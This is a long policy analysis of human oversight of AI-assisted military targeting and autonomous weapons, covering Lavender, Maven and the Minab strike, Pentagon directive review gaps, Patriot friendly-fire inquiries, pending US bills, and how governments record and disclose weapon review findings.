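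If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 mistakes. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could go through the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The army didn't strike everyone on the list, so these figures show its scale rather than the number of attacks.

The 90% figure also depends on who counted as a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source didn't consider militants. A check that used the same loose definition would have marked the identification of such an employee as correct.

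The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement affects the legal question because the case for reviewing software that scores people for attack is much stronger than the case for reviewing an ordinary database, which hardly anyone would call a means of warfare.

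### Maven and the strike on Minab

American forces used Maven in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because many people would have worked at the same time and planners had probably prepared some targets well before the war.

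The Pentagon expanded Maven's role during the war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported on 21 March that every US combatant command already used it. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had decided to make it a program of record, which gives it stable funding. CSIS notes that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and can't yet direct thousands of drones in real time.

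Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Marijan reports in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that it killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Newsweek puts the number of children at about 120. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

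Maven's part in the mistake is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

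The suggested causes could all have contributed. An old record might have listed the site as military, software might have ranked it highly because of that record, and an officer might have approved it because the record and the ranking agreed. To find out, investigators would need to know how the site got onto the list, how old the latest picture was, who received the warnings and what the approving officer saw.

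Outdated records can also cause such mistakes without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. According to the US government, the CIA had marked a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on the map, and military databases still showed the embassy at its former address. Minab is therefore strong evidence that human approval doesn't prevent a disastrous error, but much weaker evidence that the software caused the error.

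### The 2026 targeting doctrine and Congress

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, when its use of AI was already under scrutiny. Bloomberg revealed the change in June after seeing internal documents. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the new text opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

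Sputnik, a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless, gives more detail. Its *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might require fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson replied that the revision followed a comprehensive study lasting several years.

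If that summary is accurate, the change would matter for the directive, because software that starts an attack while a person only supervises looks much more like an autonomous weapon than a source of advice. If the Pentagon accepted that the software and the missiles together formed a weapon system, an offensive system of this kind would need the senior review, which a change of doctrine can't waive.

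On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named decision-support systems and autonomous targeting tools among the technologies changing how militaries behave. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses were concerned that AI leaves people less time to intervene, so human approval may not amount to control. The five listed witnesses came from campaign groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing did little to settle what had happened in Minab.

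The House Armed Services Committee had already proposed to close part of the gap. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The new guidelines would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including software that develops targets or recommends attacks. The proposal is Section 1513 in a subcommittee text.

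Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check each other's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight, but worried that restrictions wouldn't loosen quickly enough as the technology improved.

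The provision calls for guidelines, so it wouldn't necessarily require the three senior officials to review Maven. It is also unclear whether the provision survived House-Senate negotiations. Horowitz, who was less worried than many about the new directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the central role of humans in decisions about force.

### Whether quick approval differs from autonomy

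Critics argue that a person who quickly approves a machine's suggestions adds little to what the machine would do alone. Marijan warns that human judgment could become procedural. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that militaries are using AI to help choose targets, decide how to attack them and estimate the likely harm to civilians. If software does all three, the approving officer may have little left to judge independently.

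David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that AI supporting the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, is critically different from AI controlling it. On this view, what matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

One way to test these positions is to ask how often the person changes the result. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a tool recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A machine acting alone would attack all 100 wrong targets. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each entry and sees only the tool's own summary might reject 10 of them, leaving 90. An officer who spends ten minutes on each and has a recent picture from another source might reject 70, leaving 30. The directive would treat both officers as having selected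 every target.

In the first case the critics are mostly right, at least about accuracy. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the officer might do even worse. Deptula's distinction still has some value, because the officer can halt the attacks after learning of a mistake, and investigators have someone to question. But it doesn't show which of the two kinds of officer an army employs.

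More careful approval takes more staff time. One person spending 20 seconds on each entry can check 1,000 entries in under six hours, but at ten minutes each the same work takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. An army that adopted the tool to reduce its staff would have to give up some of that reduction.

Extra time also helps only if the officer has information that the tool lacks. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, an officer could study the entry for an hour and still approve the target. With a recent picture of children in the yard, the officer could see the error in a few seconds.

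The senior review can therefore scrutinize more closely the system that leaves more to human judgment. Three top officials must approve the munition's search mode, even if a commander has watched the ten square kilometres it will search all morning and found only tanks. A tool that recommends hundreds of targets a day across a whole country needs no such approval if an officer clicks on each one.

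## From an approved weapon to a specific attack

The senior officials who approve the loitering munition's search mode judge a design, a plan for using it, test results and a training course, possibly years before a war. Whether a person controls a particular attack depends on facts those officials could not have known, such as who is living in the search area, what the enemy has learned about the munition and how long the operator has been awake.

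Suppose reviewers approved the weapon's search mode for open desert. Two years later, a division wants to use it against tanks hiding at the edge of a town. Engineers have since updated the recognition software, and the enemy has begun fitting parked trucks with plywood turrets with small heaters inside.

### How the approval reaches the battlefield

The most direct link between the review and the attack is a written limit, such as "open desert, in daylight". The Department of Defense directive refers to the "scope" of an earlier approval, but it doesn't require officials to state limits in a particular form or send them to the units using the weapon. If the approval covers "arid terrain", the division's staff could reasonably decide that a desert town qualifies. Only somebody with both the approval and the plan of attack, perhaps a lawyer or weapons specialist at headquarters, could spot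 the mismatch. Engineers can make some limits harder to overlook by loading the munition with a map of places it must not search.

Doctrine and training teach operators to apply the weapon's limits by habit. The services must review both periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can't do, but the directive sets no interval. An operator who trained for the desert learns that a warm, truck-sized object in the search area is probably military, but near a town it probably isn't. An observer would find this failure hard to notice, because an operator who has stopped checking targets looks much like one who has no reason to cancel an attack. An instructor could detect it by testing the crew on scenes from the town before the mission.

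Commanders issue rules of engagement for the actual campaign, so the rules can reflect things the reviewers didn't know. For the town, the rules might forbid search mode within two kilometres of houses or require video less than ten minutes old. If they are too loose, an operator can follow all of them and still destroy a family's truck, and an investigation might never start because nobody broke a rule. The military lawyers who help to draft the rules could notice this problem beforehand if somebody has told them how the munition tends to fail.

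Paragraph 2.12 of the directive requires combatant commanders to use a weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing, certification, training, doctrine and approval. They must also take appropriate care, obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, and include the weapon in mission planning "as appropriate". The paragraph is broad enough to forbid the attack near the town if the approval covered only desert.

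But a combatant commander may oversee operations in a dozen countries, so the judgment will usually fall to the staff of a division or a battalion. Paragraph 2.12 doesn't require them to record how they compared the mission with the approval, or to tell the senior officials if they departed from the approval. Other Pentagon rules require units to report suspected violations of the law of war, but an attack outside the approval isn't necessarily a violation. The people most likely to notice a mistake by the staff would be in the chain of command that wanted the attack.

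### Monitoring after fielding

The remaining link between approval and a specific attack is the monitoring regime, which the senior officials must confirm is in place before the weapon is fielded. After that, the service that owns the weapon monitors it with the under secretary for research and engineering and the director of operational test and evaluation. The director also sets the standards for collecting data, and the director's office has lost much of its staff.

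The Department of Defense gives none of these monitoring duties to the combatant commanders, although their units see how the weapon performs. The service therefore depends on troops in the field to report back. A loitering munition makes this harder because it destroys its own camera and computer when it attacks. Unless it transmits pictures before impact, a strike on a plywood decoy may be logged as one vehicle destroyed, just as a strike on a real tank would be.

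The monitoring, if it works, mainly shows when a change calls for more testing. The directive doesn't expressly require a new senior review at that point, or that units stop using the weapon during the testing. The British rule in JSP 936 is stricter because it requires the forces to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds.

If monitoring fails, the people hit by the munition may be the first to notice. Local officials, journalists and allied troops could report a wrongful strike, but they would not know whether the software, the search area or the operator caused it.

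### The town, the update and the decoy

The three changes in the example fall under different rules.

| Change since the approval | Does it trigger a new senior review? | What the commander decides |
|---|---|---|
| Updated software | Yes, if the new algorithms differ substantially and fall outside the approval | Whether to use the new version in this attack |
| Town instead of desert | Unclear if the munition is otherwise the same; yes for a modified version with a substantially different intended environment | Whether the attack fits the approval and the law |
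| New decoy | Unclear if the munition is otherwise the same; yes for a modified version facing substantially different expected countermeasures | Whether the munition is still accurate enough to use |

The software update could affect whether the other two changes fall under the rule on new reviews. That rule covers modified versions of a weapon, so the army could argue that sending the original munition to a town is purely a matter for the commander. Once engineers have modified the munition, its intended environment and the enemy's expected countermeasures also count, so even a small update could bring the move to the town within the rule.

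The word "intended" creates a loophole for the army. If its documents still describe a desert weapon and the division wants to use it just once near a town, the army could say that the intended environment hasn't changed. Paragraph 2.12 would then be the directive's main barrier to that use, and the division's own commanders would apply it.

The operators will know about the plywood turrets before anyone at the Pentagon does. After three wasted attacks in a morning, a battalion commander could switch to column mode, shorten the search to five minutes or require an operator to approve each target by live video. These are sensible responses that reviewers could not have ordered in advance. But the commander may not know whether the new software is better or worse at rejecting decoys, and the engineers who do know may be on another continent.

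An enemy could also use the decoys to cause civilian harm as well as to waste munitions, for example by parking them beside a clinic. A munition that attacked one would be hitting what it recognised as a tank, inside the permitted area and within the permitted time. Gallego warned in the June letter to Hegseth that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm, so that host countries would restrict American access to bases and airspace.

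### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and computers track and classify incoming objects. Its operators can fire missiles themselves or let the system do so. Armies had used it for years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. A supervised battery defending a staffed base would be exempt from today's senior review.

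The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both airmen aboard the Tornado died instantly.

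The British board of inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. Its list of contributory factors covers nearly every link between an approved weapon and an attack:

- **Settings:** the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known Iraqi threat.
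- **Training:** the Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on false alarms.
- **Rules of engagement:** these weren't robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.
- **Communications:** the battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
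- **Identification:** the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of identification check.
- **Airspace planning:** the route back to base didn't take account of where the Patriots were.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system was likely to reclassify the aircraft when its flight path changed. A person decided to fire, so the crew were "in the loop" in the ordinary sense, but they had little information from any source other than the machine.

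The American investigation also cleared the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will sometimes fail and the other factors it identified determined what happened after this one did.

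On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report, partly because its commander had asked for a review of the findings.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, examined the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack, was a "poor match" for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

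A calculation with an invented error rate shows why this mattered. Suppose the system recognised every real missile and mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false alarms in 41,000 sorties. With only nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles over the same number of sorties, only about one alarm in 220 would be false, and a crew would have much better reason to trust every alarm. A reviewer who knew the error rate but not how many missiles and friendly sorties to expect could not tell how reliable the alarms would be.

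Better monitoring might not have prevented the deaths, because the Army already had some of the information. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that also traced the problem back to earlier exercises and tests. The briefing recommended operating Patriots manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units". Here "autonomous" seems to mean that a battery is working without its headquarters, as the battery that shot down the Tornado largely was.

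The board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot and said this would require new software, displays and training. A commander in Kuwait could have ordered crews to wait longer before firing, but could not have redesigned their screens during the war.

Such an accident happened again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired a missile that narrowly missed a second F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several causes, including the stress on crews and equipment. The strike group had entered the Red Sea seven days earlier, and the Houthis had just attacked it with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected.

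### Whether control of an attack belongs in a weapons review

Many officers and lawyers would answer that the commander, rather than a weapons review, should control an attack. The law of war already requires commanders to verify targets, take feasible precautions and call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander at the town knows about yesterday's refugees and this morning's decoys, while an under secretary in Washington doesn't. Requiring the Pentagon to approve each new situation would be slow and might lead commanders to assume that any approved attack was lawful.

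Boardman and McNeish give this position some support. They write that a chain of command can control a system's effects by deciding where, when and how to use it, and by setting conditions for aborting an attack. These decisions can draw on a wider view of the situation than the system has.

The argument is right about who should decide on a particular attack, but it is less convincing as a reason not to close the gap, because a commander can only take precautions against failures that somebody has explained. When the Patriot crew had to choose whether to fire or wait, other people had already decided the missile criteria, the training and the communications.

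Legal responsibility is also a poor tool for finding such problems. The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a munition can't commit a crime, and an honest mistake usually isn't a crime. Investigators cleared the Tornado's attackers, and White's father, an Air Force veteran, told Ricks that he didn't hold the soldiers personally responsible. That may well be fair to them, but it also means that a series of fatal accidents can go through the legal system without anyone having to change the weapon.

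### Checks before an operation and reviews after it

One remedy is a short check immediately before each operation. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification system with a control authority after take-off, according to the Ministry of Defence. The Tornado's ground crew had found its system working before the flight, but a test in the air could have caught a fault that developed later.

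For the loitering munition, the division's staff could compare the approved conditions with the planned ones: terrain, software version, known decoys, and the age of the video. This might take ten minutes. In the example, at least three conditions would differ from the approval, and an officer would have to sign for the differences or choose another weapon. The check would be of little use if the staff didn't have the approved conditions.

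Senator Schiff's HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would write part of this into law. A "designated commander" would have to carry out an independent review before a weapon attacked previously unauthorised targets or operated over a materially larger area. The bill would also make that commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. A supervised base-defence weapon would lose its exemption from senior review if its engagement zone included a densely populated area.

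The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general hundreds of kilometres away who has never seen the munition's screen. Naming the battalion commander would give the duty to someone who knows more about the attack, but it would also let more senior officers avoid blame. Another clause would bar a weapon on an uncrewed platform from picking new targets itself after losing communications. Search mode would then have to stop whenever the enemy jammed the weapon's link, which is probably when the army would want it most.

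Senator Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), focuses more on what happens afterwards. It would require records of the target data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions, so that investigators could review an engagement. This requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which could exempt munitions without a data link. The bill would also protect operators from reprisal for reporting an unreliable weapon or a bad interface. It would require retesting after a significant software update or a change of environment, and training that keeps up with updates.

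Kelly also proposes a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Pilots and controllers report near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common and often have the same causes. Units would have to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never attacked. If operators near the town cancelled 40 attacks on decorated trucks, the repository would receive 40 reports before anyone had died, whereas under the present directive the cancellations might be taken as evidence that human control was working.

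The repository in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would also cover near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD* describes a House subcommittee's proposal for a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A repository only helps if somebody acts on the reports, and the Patriot's identification problem had already appeared in repeated exercises.

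The Pentagon may soon change who would receive such reports. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command that is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The command would have "service-like authorities", and officials plan to talk to Congress by the end of December about its power to buy equipment. If one organisation both buys drones and uses them, a report about the plywood turrets could reach the engineers within days, but fewer people outside the command would be able to notice that a desert weapon had gone to a town.

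## How review findings are recorded and disclosed

People outside the chain of command can notice that a weapon approved for the desert has been sent to a town only if they know the terms of its approval. Suppose trials of the loitering munition's search mode showed that operators cancelled 80% of mistaken attacks in daylight but only half of them at dusk, so the senior officials approved the mode for daylight only. The Pentagon would initially hold both the finding and the limit in a file, and few rules require anyone to pass them on.

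### The reviewer's file

The Pentagon's 2023 directive generates a good deal of paperwork, including legal reviews, test reports and written reasons for claiming an exemption.

Far fewer rules cover how the decision itself is recorded. The directive doesn't expressly require the three officials to explain in writing why they approved or refused a weapon, to note any disagreement, or to define "appropriate" human judgment for that weapon. The munition's approval might therefore be a single line permitting search mode in daylight. The dusk figures would still be in the test report, but an officer who saw only the approval couldn't tell whether dusk was dangerous or untested.

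Several offices in the Pentagon would probably see the finding through the working group. The State Department, which speaks for the United States at the UN talks, has no representative on the group. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to agency records, so its auditors could read the file if they decided to examine the subject.

The Pentagon's ordinary rules for releasing military information to foreigners govern what allies can learn about a review. A British officer commanding an American company might be told that a weapon may be used only in daylight, but not be given the test results behind that limit.

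### The public record of US reviews

By 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review, and it is not known to have made public any other figure on the reviews. Bajak reported that its spokeswoman would not say in November 2023 whether any assessment was under way. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed such weapons. No count of reviews, approvals or refusals was publicly known by early December 2026.

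The change from "none" to "no comment" in 2023 is weak evidence about whether a review had begun. If a department declined to comment only when there was a review to disclose, its first refusal would reveal that review. A general policy of not commenting avoids this problem.

Outsiders also lost access to the annual reports of the Pentagon's testing office when it removed them from its website in 2026. Those reports could have shown whether an approved weapon worked, although they weren't about the senior review.

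### What Congress receives

Congress has passed three laws that require the Pentagon to report on the directive. One, section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, covers waivers. The other two cover changes to the rules and the approval of weapons.

Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days. If the update ordered in June 2026 dropped the check on risk to non-targets, for example, the secretary would have to explain why, but Congress would learn of it only after the change. The law doesn't cover changes in how officials interpret the same words. If they decided that catching half of all mistakes was now "appropriate", the secretary wouldn't have to report it because the directive's text would be the same.

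Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems" every year until the end of 2029. The report should at least identify the weapons that senior officials have approved. It is less clear how it should treat a base-defence gun, which may be lethal and autonomous but needs no senior approval.

The act became law in December 2024, so the Pentagon should have delivered at least one report by now, but whether it did isn't publicly known. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in March 2026 without mentioning any completed report, and none was publicly available by early December. The committees could confirm that they had received a report without revealing anything about a weapon.

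Even a report submitted on time might omit the finding about dusk, since it could be complete with only the munition's name and approval date. A member of Congress could ask for the test results in a closed hearing, but would first need a reason to ask about dusk.

### The proposed incident repository

The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create another record, covering what happens after approval. According to the Arms Control Association, a repository would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If, for example, units reported 30 mistaken attacks that operators had cancelled only just in time, 24 of them at dusk, even someone who had never seen the original test report would notice the pattern. Reviewers could also compare the reports with what they had expected from the trials.

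How much this helps depends on who can read the entries. If only the army can read them, the navy might buy a different munition with the same recognition software and have to discover the weakness itself. The Arms Control Association's account doesn't cover who has access.

Aviation offers a partial model. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and controllers, removes identifying details, and puts many of the reports in a public database. This works because nobody is trying to cause the accidents they describe. An anonymous report that a munition confuses tractors with tanks at dusk would still help an enemy, so a public database of weapon reports might have to give only totals, such as the number of near misses caused by recognition errors, lost communications or poor training.

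### What the UK ministry publishes

The UK Ministry of Defence publishes more about its procedures than most governments do. Part 1 of its policy JSP 936 is public, as are minutes of the ministry's AI ethics panel and *Laying the Groundwork*, the 2025 report on how its organisations apply the policy. In 2016 the ministry's doctrine centre published *UK Weapon Reviews*, a booklet on how military lawyers carry out the reviews that Article 36 requires.

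None of this shows the result for a particular weapon. If the British Army bought the munition, the finding about dusk might affect its risk rating and its assurance argument, but the ministry would keep both internal.

A journalist could ask for the file under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets the ministry withhold privileged legal advice and information whose release would harm defence, but in both cases officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. They would almost certainly withhold the dusk figures, but would find it harder to justify refusing to say how many legal reviews they had completed in a year.

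A figure for autonomous weapons alone would be harder to get. The ministry told the House of Lords committee on AI in weapons that it didn't want to adopt a definition of them, partly because a narrow one could soon be out of date. This concern is reasonable, but without a definition the ministry can't easily count how many autonomous weapons it has reviewed, approved or rejected.

In its 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, the committee accepted that some information was highly sensitive, but pointed out that Parliament has established ways of handling it. It also warned the government against using secrecy to avoid accountability. Parliament still has no equivalent of the yearly report to Congress that section 1066 requires.

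### Legal reviews in other countries

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I and therefore have to review new weapons, but far fewer are known to have a standing procedure for doing so. When the International Committee of the Red Cross published its guide to these reviews in 2006, only six states had given the Committee the rules establishing their procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a compendium describing the practice of about ten states. Specialists have generally estimated that around 20 states or fewer have a known formal procedure.

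These figures are minimums, since a state can review weapons without telling anyone. They also show that treaty membership does not reliably indicate whether a state reviews weapons. The United States is on the Red Cross list although it never joined the protocol. Ukraine's delegate told the UN talks that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures and some parties have none, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

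States publish their review procedures much more often than their results. Sweden, for example, set up its reviewing body by a public ordinance. The United States has released a few legal reviews of individual weapons, including one of combat shotguns that appeared in *The Army Lawyer*, a military law journal, in 1997. That review described the weapon's history, the legal objections to it and the reasons for rejecting them. However, little about a shotgun is secret, and no state is publicly known to have released a full legal review of an autonomous weapon.

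Governments seem more willing to discuss their reviews with each other. Australia has convened expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Government experts spent the first day of the Geneva meeting describing their national practices. A small defence ministry could learn from such a meeting how to organise a review and which specialists it needs, but not whether a munition it was about to buy had performed poorly at dusk.

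### Reviews at the UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have encouraged states to share their review practices without addressing whether they should disclose their findings. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, proposed that states "should" conduct legal reviews and encouraged a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. An international Red Cross conference had called for much the same in 2003.

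The draft introduced the reviews as something states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for that phrase to be removed because many states already have a legal obligation to conduct the reviews.

The wording on reviews had become stronger by the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a speaker from Utrecht University, the text now used "must" for states that international law already obliges to conduct reviews. The exchange of practices remained voluntary. Britain's delegate thought this exchange made the paragraph particularly valuable because it could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. United Nations records of an earlier meeting that week show that Pakistan's delegate said the balance between sharing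 and security was right and wanted to keep it.

The same speaker from Utrecht made the most specific proposal on records, which was that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. For the munition, a log might show which vehicle the software chose, the confidence score it gave and when the operator saw the alert. Investigators could then tell whether a mistake at dusk came from the camera, the software or a tired soldier. The proposal didn't require states to show the logs to anyone.

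Even a draft paragraph calling on states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents met resistance. Russia's delegate wanted to delete it, calling it an attempt to interfere in domestic affairs. Pakistan's delegate replied that the paragraph left each state free to choose its own institutions and procedures.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Shortly beforehand, Türkiye stated its understanding of the text, according to a United Nations transcript. It said that each state would conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations, and that nothing in the report would require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A buyer of the munition might want that material, because poor performance at dusk could come from having too few dusk images in the training data.

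The report's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system could make disclosure more useful. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the purpose of its design. The American categories depend partly on intention, so the Pentagon could record a munition with dormant search software as semi-autonomous, while the UN description would probably cover it. Two governments could therefore honestly publish different totals for the same weapons unless they agreed on a definition.

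The description might also make it harder to decide what to review. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, points out that the description covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together". In a network, a drone might find a target, software might confirm it and a third system might fire, and the combination could change from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that states might then have to review parts that aren't weapons in themselves. Findings about the drone's camera and the munition could end up in separate files, with nobody responsible for reading both.

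The group asked the convention's review conference to endorse its work and decide what should come next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

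The conference met in November 2026 and agreed to continue talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement, which left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Public accounts of the outcome don't mention any duty to publish review findings.

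### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for keeping findings secret is that many of them reveal how to defeat the weapon. An enemy who learned that operators miss half of the weapon's mistakes at dusk could put out decoys at that time. The approved limits can be just as useful to an enemy, since a tank commander who knows that a weapon is approved only for daylight can move at night.

Governments also have to protect information that belongs to others. A manufacturer may have supplied its training data on condition that competitors never see it, and an ally may have provided the images. Lawyers who expect their advice to appear in the press or in court may also leave out their doubts, and senior officials would then decide on the basis of a less honest review.

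These are good reasons to withhold error rates, software details and candid legal advice. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of reviews, which the Pentagon disclosed in 2019 without any obvious harm. They also don't justify withholding the details from a committee with security clearances.

Secrecy harms the government too. The officials who decide what to withhold may be the ones a finding would embarrass, and a weakness few people know about can persist for years. Secrecy also makes official reassurances less convincing. American diplomats have called their country's practice the "gold standard", but other governments can read only the rules. The Pentagon would have a much better argument if it could show that the senior review had delayed or changed even one weapon.

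Disclosure wouldn't necessarily make the reviews stricter. If governments had to publish refusals, officials might prefer to persuade a service to withdraw its weapon quietly. A service might also be more likely to claim an exemption if the published figures left out exempt weapons.

### What governments could release

Different readers need different parts of the file. A battalion needs the daylight limit and the reason for it, while a voter mainly needs to know that somebody tested whether operators catch mistakes and that the result affected the decision. Governments could publish quite a lot without giving away the weaknesses of individual weapons:

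| Release | What outsiders would learn | Main risk | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of reviews, approvals, refusals, withdrawals, exemptions and waivers | How often officials use the review and whether it ever stops a weapon | A small number could expose a secret programme | Totals covering several years |
| The questions officials ask | What "appropriate" means in practice | Low, if the questions are general | No figures for particular weapons |
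| A summary for each weapon already public | Who chooses targets and what kinds of limits apply | An enemy could exploit the limits | Broad descriptions |
| An auditor's confirmation | Whether the evidence met the government's own standard | More people see the secret file | Auditors with security clearance |
| Old reviews | How officials reasoned | Newer weapons may share the same software | A check before release |

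The counts would have to include weapons that skipped the review. Suppose that over five years the American services proposed 60 weapons with some autonomy. They classified 48 as semi-autonomous, claimed exemptions for nine and sent three to the senior officials, who approved two and refused one. Reporting only that officials reviewed three weapons and refused one would make the process sound strict, even though nine of the 12 autonomous weapons, or 75%, never reached them.

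The number of refusals can also mislead. If officials had refused none of the three, it might have been because they would approve anything submitted to them, or because the working group had already persuaded the services to fix or abandon the worst designs. Counting the weapons that services withdrew or redesigned would help distinguish between these explanations.

A public summary for the munition could fit in a paragraph. It might state that a commander chooses the search area and type of vehicle, that an operator can call off an attack, and that officials approved the weapon only for certain conditions. It could add that officials tested soldiers in trials that included deliberate mistakes and set a minimum share of those mistakes for the soldiers to catch. It would leave out the model of tank, the figures and the word "daylight".

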